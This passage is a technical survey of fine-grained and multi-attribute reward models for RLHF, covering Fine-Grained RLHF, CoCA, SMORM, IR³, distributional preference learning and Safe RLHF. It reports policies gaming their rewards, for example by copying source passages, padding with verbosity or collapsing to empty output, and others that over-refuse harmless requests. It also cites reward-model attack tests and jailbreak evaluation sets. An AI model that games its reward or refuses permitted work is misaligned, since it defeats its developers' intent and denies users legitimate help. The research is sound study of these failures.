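| All written answers | 0.508 | 0.756 | 0.044 | 49.63 |
| Preference RLHF | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 | 49.84 |
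| Fine-Grained RLHF | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 49.93 |

Fine-Grained RLHF trained against the same reward models that produced these scores, which partly explains its lead over preference RLHF. ROUGE scores, which were not part of the reward, differ little between the two methods. The human evaluation is more informative. On 200 test questions, workers found fewer irrelevant and false segments in answers from Fine-Grained RLHF than in those from preference RLHF. They judged the Fine-Grained RLHF answers more complete in 19.5 percent of cases, less complete in 9.5 percent, and tied in the rest.

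The workers judging overall quality preferred Fine-Grained RLHF in 61 cases (30.5 percent) and preference RLHF in 49 (24.5 percent), with ties in the other 45 percent. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur more than a quarter of the time. The experiment therefore gives decent evidence that training on labeled errors reduces those errors, but weak evidence that readers prefer the result.

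Wu and colleagues also report that their completeness reward model picked the right answer in 70.9 percent of pairs, compared with 57.2 percent for their overall preference model and 50 percent for guessing. They take this as a sign that narrow questions are less ambiguous than overall comparisons. This is plausible, but the completeness labels came from a program that ranks answers by a fixed rule, while the preference labels came from people weighing several kinds of error. The program is more consistent, and consistent labels are easier to predict.

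A more accurate reward model also may not produce a better policy. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained T5 models on the same questions with reward models of varying accuracy, and the moderately accurate ones produced the best policies. This finding is tentative too, because the study's evaluators were only 70 to 78 percent accurate.

### How the channels restrain each other

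Wu and colleagues then removed one reward model at a time and trained again. These results are from the development questions.

| Reward models | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | ROUGE | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 44.29 | 101.76 |
| No relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 38.52 | 179.31 |
| No factuality | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 43.18 | 78.08 |
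| No completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 43.61 | 93.92 |

Without the relevance model, the policy copied large parts of the passages into its answers. Completeness rose sharply while ROUGE fell, a sign of reward hacking. The reward formula may explain the copying. Each sentence adds 0.5 to the reward if the factuality model approves it and subtracts 0.5 if not, so at an approval rate of 77 percent an extra sentence adds about 0.27 on average. The relevance model would have subtracted about 0.15 for each sub-sentence of the same text, enough to cancel the gain from any sentence with two or more sub-sentences.

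Without the factuality model, answers became short and direct but less reliable. When the language model was asked how much it cost to raise the wrecked cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, its answer was $2 billion. In the passage, that was the cost of the entire disaster, including compensation and scrapping.

The ablation is a good argument for measuring all three qualities, because each score clearly keeps training from over-optimizing the others. But a single total that included all three scores would provide the same checks, so the ablation leaves open whether the scores need to stay separate during training.

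Keeping the reward models separate does let developers adjust the balance without collecting new labels. Wu and colleagues changed only the relevance weight:

| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 74.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 98.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 109.63 |

A higher weight produced shorter, more focused answers, but they left more out and contained more factual errors. The policy needed a new training run for each setting, whereas the agents with successor features could adapt to new weights at once. *Bone Soups* (2025) uses the released questions and reward models to test whether developers can instead merge trained models to get the balance they want.

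### A cleaner test with one kind of error

A second experiment covered only one error type, toxic language. GPT-2 large continued prompts that tend to produce toxic text, and Perspective, an automated detector, scored the toxicity of the results from 0 to 1. The whole-text reward was 1 minus the final score. The sentence-level reward was the score before each sentence minus the score after it.

If the running score starts at 0 and reaches 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6 after three sentences, the sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and 0, so the second sentence receives most of the penalty. The sentence rewards add up to −0.6, while the whole-text reward is 0.4. This difference is the same for every complete text with the same starting score, so the two methods rank those texts identically and differ only in where they place the reward.

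Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations per prompt and averaged the toxicity score of the most toxic one across prompts. The average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the whole-text reward and 0.081 with the sentence-level reward. The sentence-level model also wrote more fluently by an automatic measure. However, it trained with a lighter drift penalty, 0.1 instead of 0.3, and lighter penalties tended to lower toxicity. They also tended to hurt fluency, so the penalty probably doesn't explain the whole gain. This is fairly good evidence that giving rewards sentence by sentence helps, but the experiment didn't test separating feedback by aspect because it scored only toxicity.

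### Separating placement from aspect

The question-answering experiment can't settle whether separate feedback is better than a single reward, because the labels and the tuning changed along with where the rewards were given and which aspects of the answer they scored. It left out the obvious comparison with a model trained on the same three scores, added up and given once at the end of the answer. The test questions were also of the same kind as the training questions, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar prompts.

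In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) came closer to isolating the effect of where rewards are placed. An automatic evaluator marked errors in translations as minor, major or critical. One model received a reward for each token, and another received a weighted average for the whole translation. On an English-French test, the per-token model scored 87.17 on COMET22, a learned quality measure, against 86.08 for the model trained on the averaged reward. But that gain depended on new severity weights. With the evaluator's standard weights, the per-token model scored 85.97, no better than the model trained on the averaged reward.

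Human raters compared translations from a model trained with per-token scores and a model trained with a more standard score for the whole translation. They found no clear difference on a test with short texts, but rated the per-token model 2.3 points higher out of 100 on a test that included longer texts. This fits the idea that marking an error's location helps more in longer texts, where the error could be in more places.

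*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) updated the experiment with human labels and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons, which took only 9 percent longer than choosing between two answers. The model then revised each disliked passage and was trained to prefer the revised version. In human comparisons, it reached an Elo rating (a score based on wins and losses) of 1634, against 1465 for training on ordinary choices. It still reached 1620 when the number of training pairs was matched. However, the gain reflects the combined effect of location, stated reasons and rewriting.

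Rewarding individual sentences or tokens doesn't always require labeling them individually. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) learns sentence scores from preferences between whole answers. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides one whole-answer reward among sentences and then tokens, keeping the total fixed. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model's gradients to estimate how much each token contributed to the judge's verdict. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the score on a research question-answering benchmark from 65.9 to 68.9.

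Denser feedback can also backfire. In *WorkForceAgent-R1* (2025), a study of agents that operate websites, partial credit for text resembling the correct action led to reward hacking. The average reward quickly reached nearly 0.6, then fluctuated widely while responses shrank to almost nothing. The feedback was denser because it gave partial credit, not because it rewarded more points within each response.

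Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, found that where credit is placed can make an agent worse. Their agents handled retail requests through five to eight tool calls, such as looking up a customer and then changing an order. The checker detected progress only when the database changed, which happened on a single turn in 98 percent of runs. They trained agents on the same batch of runs with the same credit, distributed in different ways. Spreading it evenly raised the score from 0.522 before training to 0.563. Concentrating it on the turns that showed progress gave 0.510, and concentrating it on random turns gave 0.513. The version that targeted progress gave no credit to the lookups, which were necessary but didn't change the database. Zhou and colleagues recommend the random version as a standard control, since a method that places credit well should at least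 beat random placement.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, ran this control and also separated aspect from placement. A judge model checks each answer against a list of criteria. For answer $i$ and criterion $j$, let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not, $\bar z_j$ the average over the group of sampled answers, and $s_j$ the criterion's share of the points. The advantage of token $t$ is

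$$\hat A_{i,t} = \sum_j s_j\,(z_{ij} - \bar z_j)\,\omega_{ij,t}.$$

The weights $\omega_{ij,t}$ average 1 over the answer. If they all equal 1, every token gets the same advantage, as in ordinary training on the total. To set the weights for a criterion, CoCA compares the policy's next-token predictions with and without that criterion in its prompt and gives more weight to tokens where the predictions change most. It does this for the two criteria with the largest credits and spreads the credits for the others evenly across tokens.

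This means that training on separate rewards is no longer equivalent to training on their sum. In the earlier coding example, the long but working answer A was 0.5 above average on tests and 0.5 below on length, so its total advantage was zero. If the two advantages are applied to different tokens, training can reinforce the working loop and discourage the padding around it.

Zhu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with four ways of assigning credit and averaged its scores over seven medical and scientific benchmarks.

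| Placement of credit | Average score |
|---|---|
| Separate pattern for each criterion | 64.5 |
| One shared pattern for the total | 61.7 |
| Even | 60.3 |
| Separate patterns, shuffled positions | 53.1 |

Placing credit with a shared pattern scored 1.4 points higher than even placement, and using separate patterns for the criteria added another 2.8, for a total gain of 4.2 points. The shuffled version did much worse than even placement, so the positions carried information. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the setting that controls how sharply credit concentrates was set to the value where average scores peaked in each field.

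The gains also extended to questions from outside the training datasets, though still within the fields the models had trained on. Compared with even placement, the medical model improved from 47.5 to 54.3 on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, and from 73.8 to 77.6 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The science model improved from 51.6 to 54.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

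## Reward models trained on attribute scores

Fine-Grained RLHF used a separate reward model for each type of error. A design that needs less compute uses one network that processes an answer once and outputs several scores, each covering the whole answer. Developers have mostly built such models to make rewards more accurate or easier to inspect. A model with these advantages may not be harder to exploit, because training pushes the policy toward answers unlike any that the raters saw.

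Attribute scores may offer some protection against reward hacking because they can restrain each other, as the three reward models in Fine-Grained RLHF did. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, with a weighted sum of scores, a trick raises the total only if its weighted gain on the score it exploits exceeds its weighted losses on the others. A trick that lowers no other score therefore still raises the total. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), an image generator rewarded only for drawing the requested objects simplified or dropped the background. Adding a reward for human preference delayed the hacking and made it milder, but shortcuts could still take over if training went on long enough.

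Attribute labels might also help earlier, while the reward model is learning. A network trained to predict correctness and verbosity separately needs internal features that distinguish them, and its overall score can then use those features.

### HelpSteer2 and ArmoRM

The attribute ratings in much of this work come from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a public dataset. At least three people rated each of about 21,000 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The developers discarded about half of all the ratings to improve quality.

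Of the five attributes, helpfulness and correctness overlap the most, with a correlation of 0.94. Complexity and verbosity are more distinct, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.06 with helpfulness. Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict verbosity can learn to distinguish it from quality. But when they trained a policy with PPO, they left out verbosity and complexity and combined the other three attributes into a single reward: 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. They also used SteerLM, which trained the policy to write answers that match requested ratings on all five attributes.

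Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) followed up with *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which added choices between the two answers to each prompt, so that training on ratings and training on preferences could be compared on matched data. They trained 70-billion-parameter Llama models and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. A model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, one trained on all five attributes scored 92.4, and an ordinary preference model scored 91.5, so the four extra attributes didn't improve accuracy. However, RewardBench uses a fixed set of answers, so it doesn't measure how accurate a reward model remains when a policy is trained against it and may learn to exploit its errors.

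ArmoRM changes how the attributes are combined. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note that safety should count for more when a prompt invites a dangerous answer than when it asks for help with math. Their model predicts 19 attribute scores, $r_k$, and a small gating network reads the prompt and sets the weights:

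$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\,\big(r_k(x,y) - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbosity}}(x,y)\big).$$

The weights $g_k$ are never negative and add up to 1. Most of the attribute scores rose with verbosity, so the developers chose each $\lambda_k$ to make the corrected score uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset. The corrected score can still become correlated with verbosity if a policy writes answers unlike those in the reference data.

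ArmoRM scored 89.0 on a version of RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary preference model it was built on. ArmoRM also learned from many more labels, including ratings from eight datasets, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of separate attributes. The study didn't train a policy against ArmoRM. Inspecting the attribute scores can reveal a problem, such as a score that depends mostly on length, but a policy still optimizes the total. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) accordingly defines hacking as a property of the combined reward rather than of any one channel.

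### One network with two heads

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested exploitability directly. Their reward model, SMORM, uses a language model to turn a prompt and answer into a list of features, $f_\theta(x,y)$. Two linear heads read the same features. The scalar head, $w_S$, outputs an overall score, and the attribute head, $W_M$, outputs one score per attribute. Training minimizes

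$$-\mathbb{E}_{D_S}\Big[\log \sigma\big(w_S^\top f_\theta(x,y_c) - w_S^\top f_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{D_M}\,\big\lVert W_M^\top f_\theta(x,y) - \mathbf{r} \big\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss on a set of preference pairs, $D_S$. The second is the squared error in predicting the attribute ratings $\mathbf{r}$ in another dataset, $D_M$. Both terms update $\theta$, so the attribute ratings also affect the features that the scalar head uses.

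For the main test, the preferences came from the Skywork80K dataset and the attribute ratings from HelpSteer2. Zhang and colleagues kept only the HelpSteer2 examples that also appeared in Skywork80K, so SMORM received extra labels but no extra answers. Once trained, SMORM can score an answer with the scalar head, the average of the attribute scores, or the average of both heads, and in every case the policy gets a single number.

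### The test on unfamiliar prompts

The policy's prompts came from a different collection, Unified-Feedback, so the reward models scored answers to prompts unlike those in their training data. The policy and the reward models all started from Gemma 2B, a small language model. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, provided the gold score.

Zhang and colleagues applied optimization pressure in two ways. One was PPO on 20,000 prompts, with the drift penalty set to zero. The other was best-of-n selection, which samples $n$ answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger $n$ means stronger selection, which they measured as

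$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

They raised $n$ from 1 to 405, where the divergence is about 5.

SMORM was compared with four alternatives. The simplest was a scalar model trained only on preferences. Another combined the scores of two separately trained networks, one for preferences and one for attributes.

*ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with two heads, one for quality and one for length. Training fits the sum of the two heads' scores to the raters' choices. An added loss pushes the quality score's correlation with length toward 0 and the length score's correlation with length toward 1. The developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality score alone. In their own tests, this policy gave better answers at a given length than policies trained with an ordinary reward model, even when they extensively tuned the training runs that used the ordinary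 model.

GRM, from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), keeps training the network to generate text while it learns to score answers, to preserve the general features the network learned in pretraining.

Zhang and colleagues report the results as curves, which showed these patterns:

| Reward model | Gold score under PPO | Gold score under best-of-n |
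|---|---|---|
| Plain scalar | Poor | Better than the separate pair |
| ODIN | Fell | Rose modestly |
| GRM | Rose | Fell as selection grew stronger |
| Separate pair | Rose steadily | Rose, but stayed below plain scalar |
| SMORM, scalar head | Among the two best | Among the two best |
| SMORM, both heads | Among the two best | Among the two best |

ODIN targets one known bias, so even if its quality score no longer rewards length, a policy can exploit the score's other flaws.

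The separate pair did well under PPO, which supports the idea that attribute scores add protection. Its poor result under best-of-n probably reflects a weak attribute model. In a related accuracy test, a Gemma 2B model trained only on HelpSteer2 attributes scored 55.8 on RewardBench, where guessing gives about 50. Averaging such a model with a better one adds noise to every score, and picking the best of 405 answers favors those whose scores were inflated by the noise.

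Zhang and colleagues also scored the trained policies' answers on five attributes. After PPO with the plain scalar model, answers scored higher on verbosity and complexity but lower on helpfulness, correctness and coherence. With SMORM's scalar head, all five scores rose. This comparison is partly circular because SMORM's own attribute head produced the scores.

### Why the scalar head does as well alone

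SMORM's scalar head performed about as well alone as it did when averaged with the attribute scores. Training the policy therefore didn't require the attribute scores, either as a vector or as part of a total. The benefit seems to come from training the reward model on attribute labels, which improves the features the scalar head uses.

Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this result. If training has fully converged, then for every answer

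$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(x,y) \;\ge\; c\,r_S(x,y) - \varepsilon,$$

where $r_S$ is the scalar score, $K$ is the number of attributes, and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. With $c = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, for example, an answer with a scalar score of 2 must have an average attribute score of at least 0.7. Raising the scalar score raises this minimum.

The key assumption is that the sum of the attribute scores tends to rise in the direction that separates chosen answers from rejected ones. This is plausible for HelpSteer2, where the other four attributes all correlate positively with helpfulness. The assumption could fail if most of the attributes conflicted with what raters chose, as brevity would if raters favored long answers.

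The theorem sets a minimum only for the average attribute score, so correctness can fall if verbosity rises enough to make up for it. If $\varepsilon$ is large, that minimum may be too low to matter. The scores are also predictions from features that both heads share, so an answer that exploits a flaw in those features can get inflated scores from both. The proof treats the features as fixed, so it would apply just as well to two heads on a frozen network and can't show that attribute labels make the features better.

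A second theorem addresses that point by showing that when the attributes and the overall preference are positively correlated, labels for one carry information about the parameters they share, which reduces the expected error of both heads. Some direct evidence also comes from RM-Bench, another test of reward models, which includes pairs of answers in the same style, one of which contains an error. Compared with training only on attributes, joint training made the features less sensitive to style, cutting the variance of the predicted differences in complexity on these pairs from 1.29 to 0.11. It also made them more sensitive to substance, raising the average predicted difference in helpfulness from 0.08 to 0.43 in favor of the correct answer.

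The benefit may not require five attributes. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a version whose second head predicted only helpfulness, and the accuracy results in *HelpSteer2-Preference* suggest that such a version might have done as well. SMORM also had more information than the plain scalar model, because it learned from ratings as well as choices.

One smaller experiment comes close to controlling for this. UltraFeedback is a dataset in which GPT models rated answers on several attributes, and its preference pairs come from those same ratings. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained only on the pairs scored 52.9 on RewardBench, while SMORM's scalar head, trained on the pairs and the ratings, scored 56.4. But converting ratings to pairs also discards how far apart two answers are, so the gain may not come from keeping the attributes separate. Both scores are close to chance, and the experiment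 measured accuracy, not resistance to reward hacking.

### How far to trust the gold score

The gold model is itself a learned reward model, so it could share the biases of the models it judges, even though it is larger and was trained on data from the same collection as the test prompts. If it overrates confident or detailed answers, a rising gold score could indicate successful reward hacking.

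*HARVE* (2026) measured how common such errors are by testing eight open reward models on pairs containing a good answer and one designed to exploit the scorer. On average, the models preferred the good answer in 68 to 84 percent of pairs. One 3-billion-parameter GRM model did so in only 21 percent of pairs that tested an attack called hedge stripping. Size alone didn't prevent these errors, since a 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

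SMORM also did better when GPT-4o, rather than the gold model, judged answers from policies trained on familiar prompts. GPT-4o chose SMORM's policy over the plain scalar model's in 75.7 percent of cases and over GRM's in 69.5 percent. This makes it less likely that the result depends on a quirk of the gold model. However, GPT-4o's instructions included level of detail as a consideration, which could favor longer answers.

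The advantage also depended on the base model used for the reward model. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on unfamiliar prompts with reward models built on Mistral 7B, neither the plain scalar model nor GRM showed clear signs of hacking. SMORM still achieved higher gold scores, but by improving answers rather than by preventing a collapse. Setting the drift penalty to zero had also made hacking easier than in ordinary RLHF.

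### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble of reward models is another way to get several scores for an answer. Its members all predict overall preference but differ in details such as their random starting weights. The developer can average their scores or take the lowest, because when one model scores an answer too high, the others may not. Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduce overoptimization. Later that year, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles don't eliminate it, because the members often make similar errors.

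Attribute labels can supply information that every member of an ensemble lacks. Zhang and colleagues compared the accuracy of an ensemble and SMORM, using Gemma 2B and 40,000 preference pairs from Unified-Feedback. SMORM was also trained on HelpSteer2's attribute ratings. The last two columns show accuracy on data from outside Unified-Feedback.

| Reward model | RewardBench | HHH Alignment | MT Bench |
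|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scalar | 64.2 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Ensemble of three | 65.2 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| GRM | 69.5 | 75.1 | 72.8 |
| SMORM, scalar head | 71.0 | 77.4 | 73.0 |

SMORM did much better than the ensemble here with only one network, but it also had more labels. With 400,000 preference pairs, the ensemble was slightly ahead on MT Bench, 73.7 to 73.4, but SMORM kept a clear lead on HHH Alignment. SMORM's lead over GRM is less certain. On RewardBench with Mistral 7B, Zhang and colleagues list GRM at 76.2 and SMORM at 77.8, but GRM's developers reported 78.3 for it. The tests of hacking under PPO and best-of-n didn't include an ensemble, so they don't show whether SMORM or an ensemble is harder to exploit.

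### Training a reward model to rewrite answers

Reward models can also learn from richer targets without new labels. Zhou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling*, used ordinary preference pairs to train a model that outputs text. The model learns to produce the chosen answer when given either answer in the pair.

A fixed rule turns the rewrite into rewards. Suppose the policy writes "Anna will call Ben on Monday" and the reward model's rewrite ends in "Tuesday" instead. If each word is one token, the first five tokens earn +1 each and "Monday" earns −1. After the first mismatch, a token earns −1 if it differs from the reward model's next prediction and 0 if it matches.

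Zhou and colleagues either gave the policy these rewards token by token or added them up and gave the total at the end. The single-total version helps separate the effect of the training target from the effect of where the rewards are given. These results are for Llama 2 7B. The lengths come from a dialogue summarization task, and the other columns from a task that rewarded safe answers. GPT-4 judged safety by comparing the answers with the starting model's.

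| Training | Summary length | Utility score | Safety win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 146.69 | −2.65 | 50% |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | 164.10 | −12.23 | 60% |
| PPO, rewriting model, one total | 144.21 | −8.22 | 64% |
| PPO, rewriting model, per token | 145.03 | −4.03 | 81% |

Ordinary PPO made the model refuse too many requests, which lowered its utility score. The rewriting model reduced this problem even when the policy received only a total reward, but giving rewards per token helped more. In a 2-billion-parameter model, the total alone gave a utility score of −9.16, barely better than ordinary PPO's −9.57, so most of the improvement in utility came from assigning rewards to individual tokens.

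The scoring rule may partly explain the shorter summaries, because after the first mismatch, extra tokens can lower the total but never raise it. When Zhou and colleagues removed the positive rewards, the two models learned to write nothing in 68.5 and 86 percent of cases.

They also trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train policies on news articles. GPT-4 preferred the per-token policy to the ordinary PPO policy in 68 to 72 percent of comparisons. This is decent evidence that the whole method carries over to new prompts, but the test didn't include the version with a single total, so it doesn't show how much the rewriting target contributed.

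Training on written feedback doesn't always help. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a model trained to write out the raters' reasons before choosing an answer scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a version trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0.

### Separating the reward after training

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for inferring what a model learned to maximize during RLHF. The method samples answers from the model before and after RLHF, then trains a new reward model to pick the post-RLHF model's answer from a group of five. In tests on models trained with known rewards, the reconstructed scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the originals.

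They then use a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features at a time. Since the reward model's last layer is linear, its score becomes approximately a sum of feature contributions:

$$\hat R(x,\tau) = \sum_i \omega_i f_i(x,\tau) + C.$$

$\tau$ is the answer, $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, and $\omega_i$ is how much that feature adds to the reward. To find the exploited features, the researchers collected known examples of hacking and flagged features whose average contribution in those examples was more than two standard deviations above normal. For a policy that had learned to write too much, they found 22 such features, which they grouped into verbosity, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding.

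The policy then trains further on a corrected reward, which either leaves out the flagged features or subtracts their contribution as a penalty. The first two columns below come from an experiment with a known gold reward, and the last two from a model that had become too cautious. InfoRM is an earlier method designed to filter irrelevant information out of the reward model.

| Method | Gold reward | Proxy minus gold | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
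|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the original reward | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Leave out flagged features | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Penalize flagged features | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |

Both corrections did better than InfoRM, and the penalty did best. The policy again trained on a single number, so the gain came from knowing which parts of the reward to change. But *IR³* needs about 100 to 500 labeled examples of the hacking it is meant to fix. These examples give it information that general-purpose defenses don't have, and needing them limits its use against kinds of hacking that nobody has noticed yet.

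## Helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, pooled or kept apart

A reward model's training data often doesn't record where each judgment came from, even when raters applied different standards. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. It could be the rater's identity, their instructions, or even the day of the week.

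The main example is HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters looked for the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. Pooling the two sets hides which standard the raters used in each comparison.

### What pooling does to the ranking

The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often they win head-to-head contests. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer option $a$ to option $b$, and there are $n$ options, the Borda count of $a$ is its average win rate against the others:

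$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \ne a} p(a,b).$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard reward model ranks options in this order. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the model can give any option any score.

The proof starts from the Bradley-Terry loss. At its minimum, the derivative with respect to each option's score $\hat u(a)$ is zero, which gives

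$$\sum_{b \ne a} \sigma\big(\hat u(a) - \hat u(b)\big) = \sum_{b \ne a} p(a,b).$$

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for $a$, and the right side is the number $a$ had in the data. An option with a higher score always has more predicted wins. So if $a$ won more often than $b$, the equation can hold for both only if $a$ has the higher score.

This ranking can differ sharply from the one based on average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of the students who rate it come from well-off families and would rather not hear about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose the chatbot can bring up one of three topics, with these invented values:

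| Topic | Value to 80% of raters | Value to 20% of raters | Average value | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pell Grants | 0 | 20 | 4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Essay advice | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Campus visits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Grants have the highest average value but get the lowest score from the pooled model. The comparisons show that a fifth of raters prefer to hear about grants, but not how much more those raters would benefit.

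The reward model can rank one answer above another that most raters prefer, and the ranking of the two can depend on which other answers the developers included. In an example from the proofs, 60 percent of raters value option A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For option B, 90 percent value it at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values option C at 2. A has the highest average value and beats each of the others by 60 to 40. But B beats C by 90 to 10, which gives B a Borda count of 0.65 against A's 0.6, so the reward model ranks B first. Without C in the dataset, it would rank A first.

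Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the average-value ranking from comparisons alone. Pooling recovers it in some cases, such as when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. But average value isn't always a better target, because it gives the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences. Another known weakness of the Borda count is that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. For example, a rater can help a favorite answer by ranking its closest rival last.

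### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning tries to detect hidden context by predicting a range of scores for each answer. In the simpler version, the reward model outputs a mean $\mu(a)$ and a standard deviation $s(a)$, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $s(a)$ pulls the prediction toward 50 percent, which suits an answer that some raters love and others reject. The second version predicts a probability for each of ten evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two separate camps.

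A developer can then score answers cautiously by using a low percentile of each answer's predicted scores. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The harmful answer's 1st percentile is about −5, compared with −1.3 for the refusal, so the refusal scores higher despite its lower mean.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF with reward models built on Llama 2 7B. In the original dataset, the prompt often revealed which standard the raters had used, because most of the prompts meant to elicit harmful behavior were in the harmlessness half. To hide the standard, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The experiment therefore shows the effect of hidden context in a deliberately difficult version of the dataset.

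They then collected 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into producing harmful content. Each pair contained a safe answer and a harmful one. The third column below shows how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher, and the last shows the model's accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred harmful answer | Helpfulness accuracy |
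|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Pooled | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Same, cautious score | Pooled | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten-score version | Pooled | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Same, cautious score | Pooled | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread helped only when the developers used it cautiously. The cautious ten-score version made about half as many errors on jailbreak prompts as the standard pooled model, but its helpfulness accuracy was 2 points lower. The test covered only reward models, so it doesn't show whether a policy trained on the cautious score would resist jailbreaks, or whether it would learn to exploit the predicted spread.

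The spread can also show that a dataset mixes different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of the variation in scores that the answers explain. For the mean-and-deviation models, that share was 0.89 with helpfulness labels and 0.77 with harmlessness labels, but only 0.53 with pooled labels.

However, the spread has no fixed scale, so a spread of 3 has no absolute meaning. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. This rescaling wouldn't change which answer has the higher cautious score either. The proposed solution adds labels that show whether an answer clears fixed quality thresholds.

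Distributional preference learning detects disagreement among raters without identifying who disagreed. A wide spread of scores could mean that safety raters objected to dangerous instructions or that impatient raters objected to a long answer, and the cautious score penalizes the response in both cases. A developer who knows which standard each rater applied can treat the two objections differently.

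### Safe RLHF: separate labels and a moving weight

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe or unsafe. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed answer to a question about becoming a serial killer could therefore win on helpfulness but lose on harmlessness.

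The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, $R$. The harmlessness labels train a cost model, $C$, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. For a pair in which $y_1$ is more harmful than $y_2$, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1 C(y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2 C(y_2)\big),$$

where $s_i$ is +1 if workers marked answer $i$ unsafe and −1 if they marked it safe. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. The other terms set a zero point by pushing unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. Without a zero point, a limit on cost would have no meaning.

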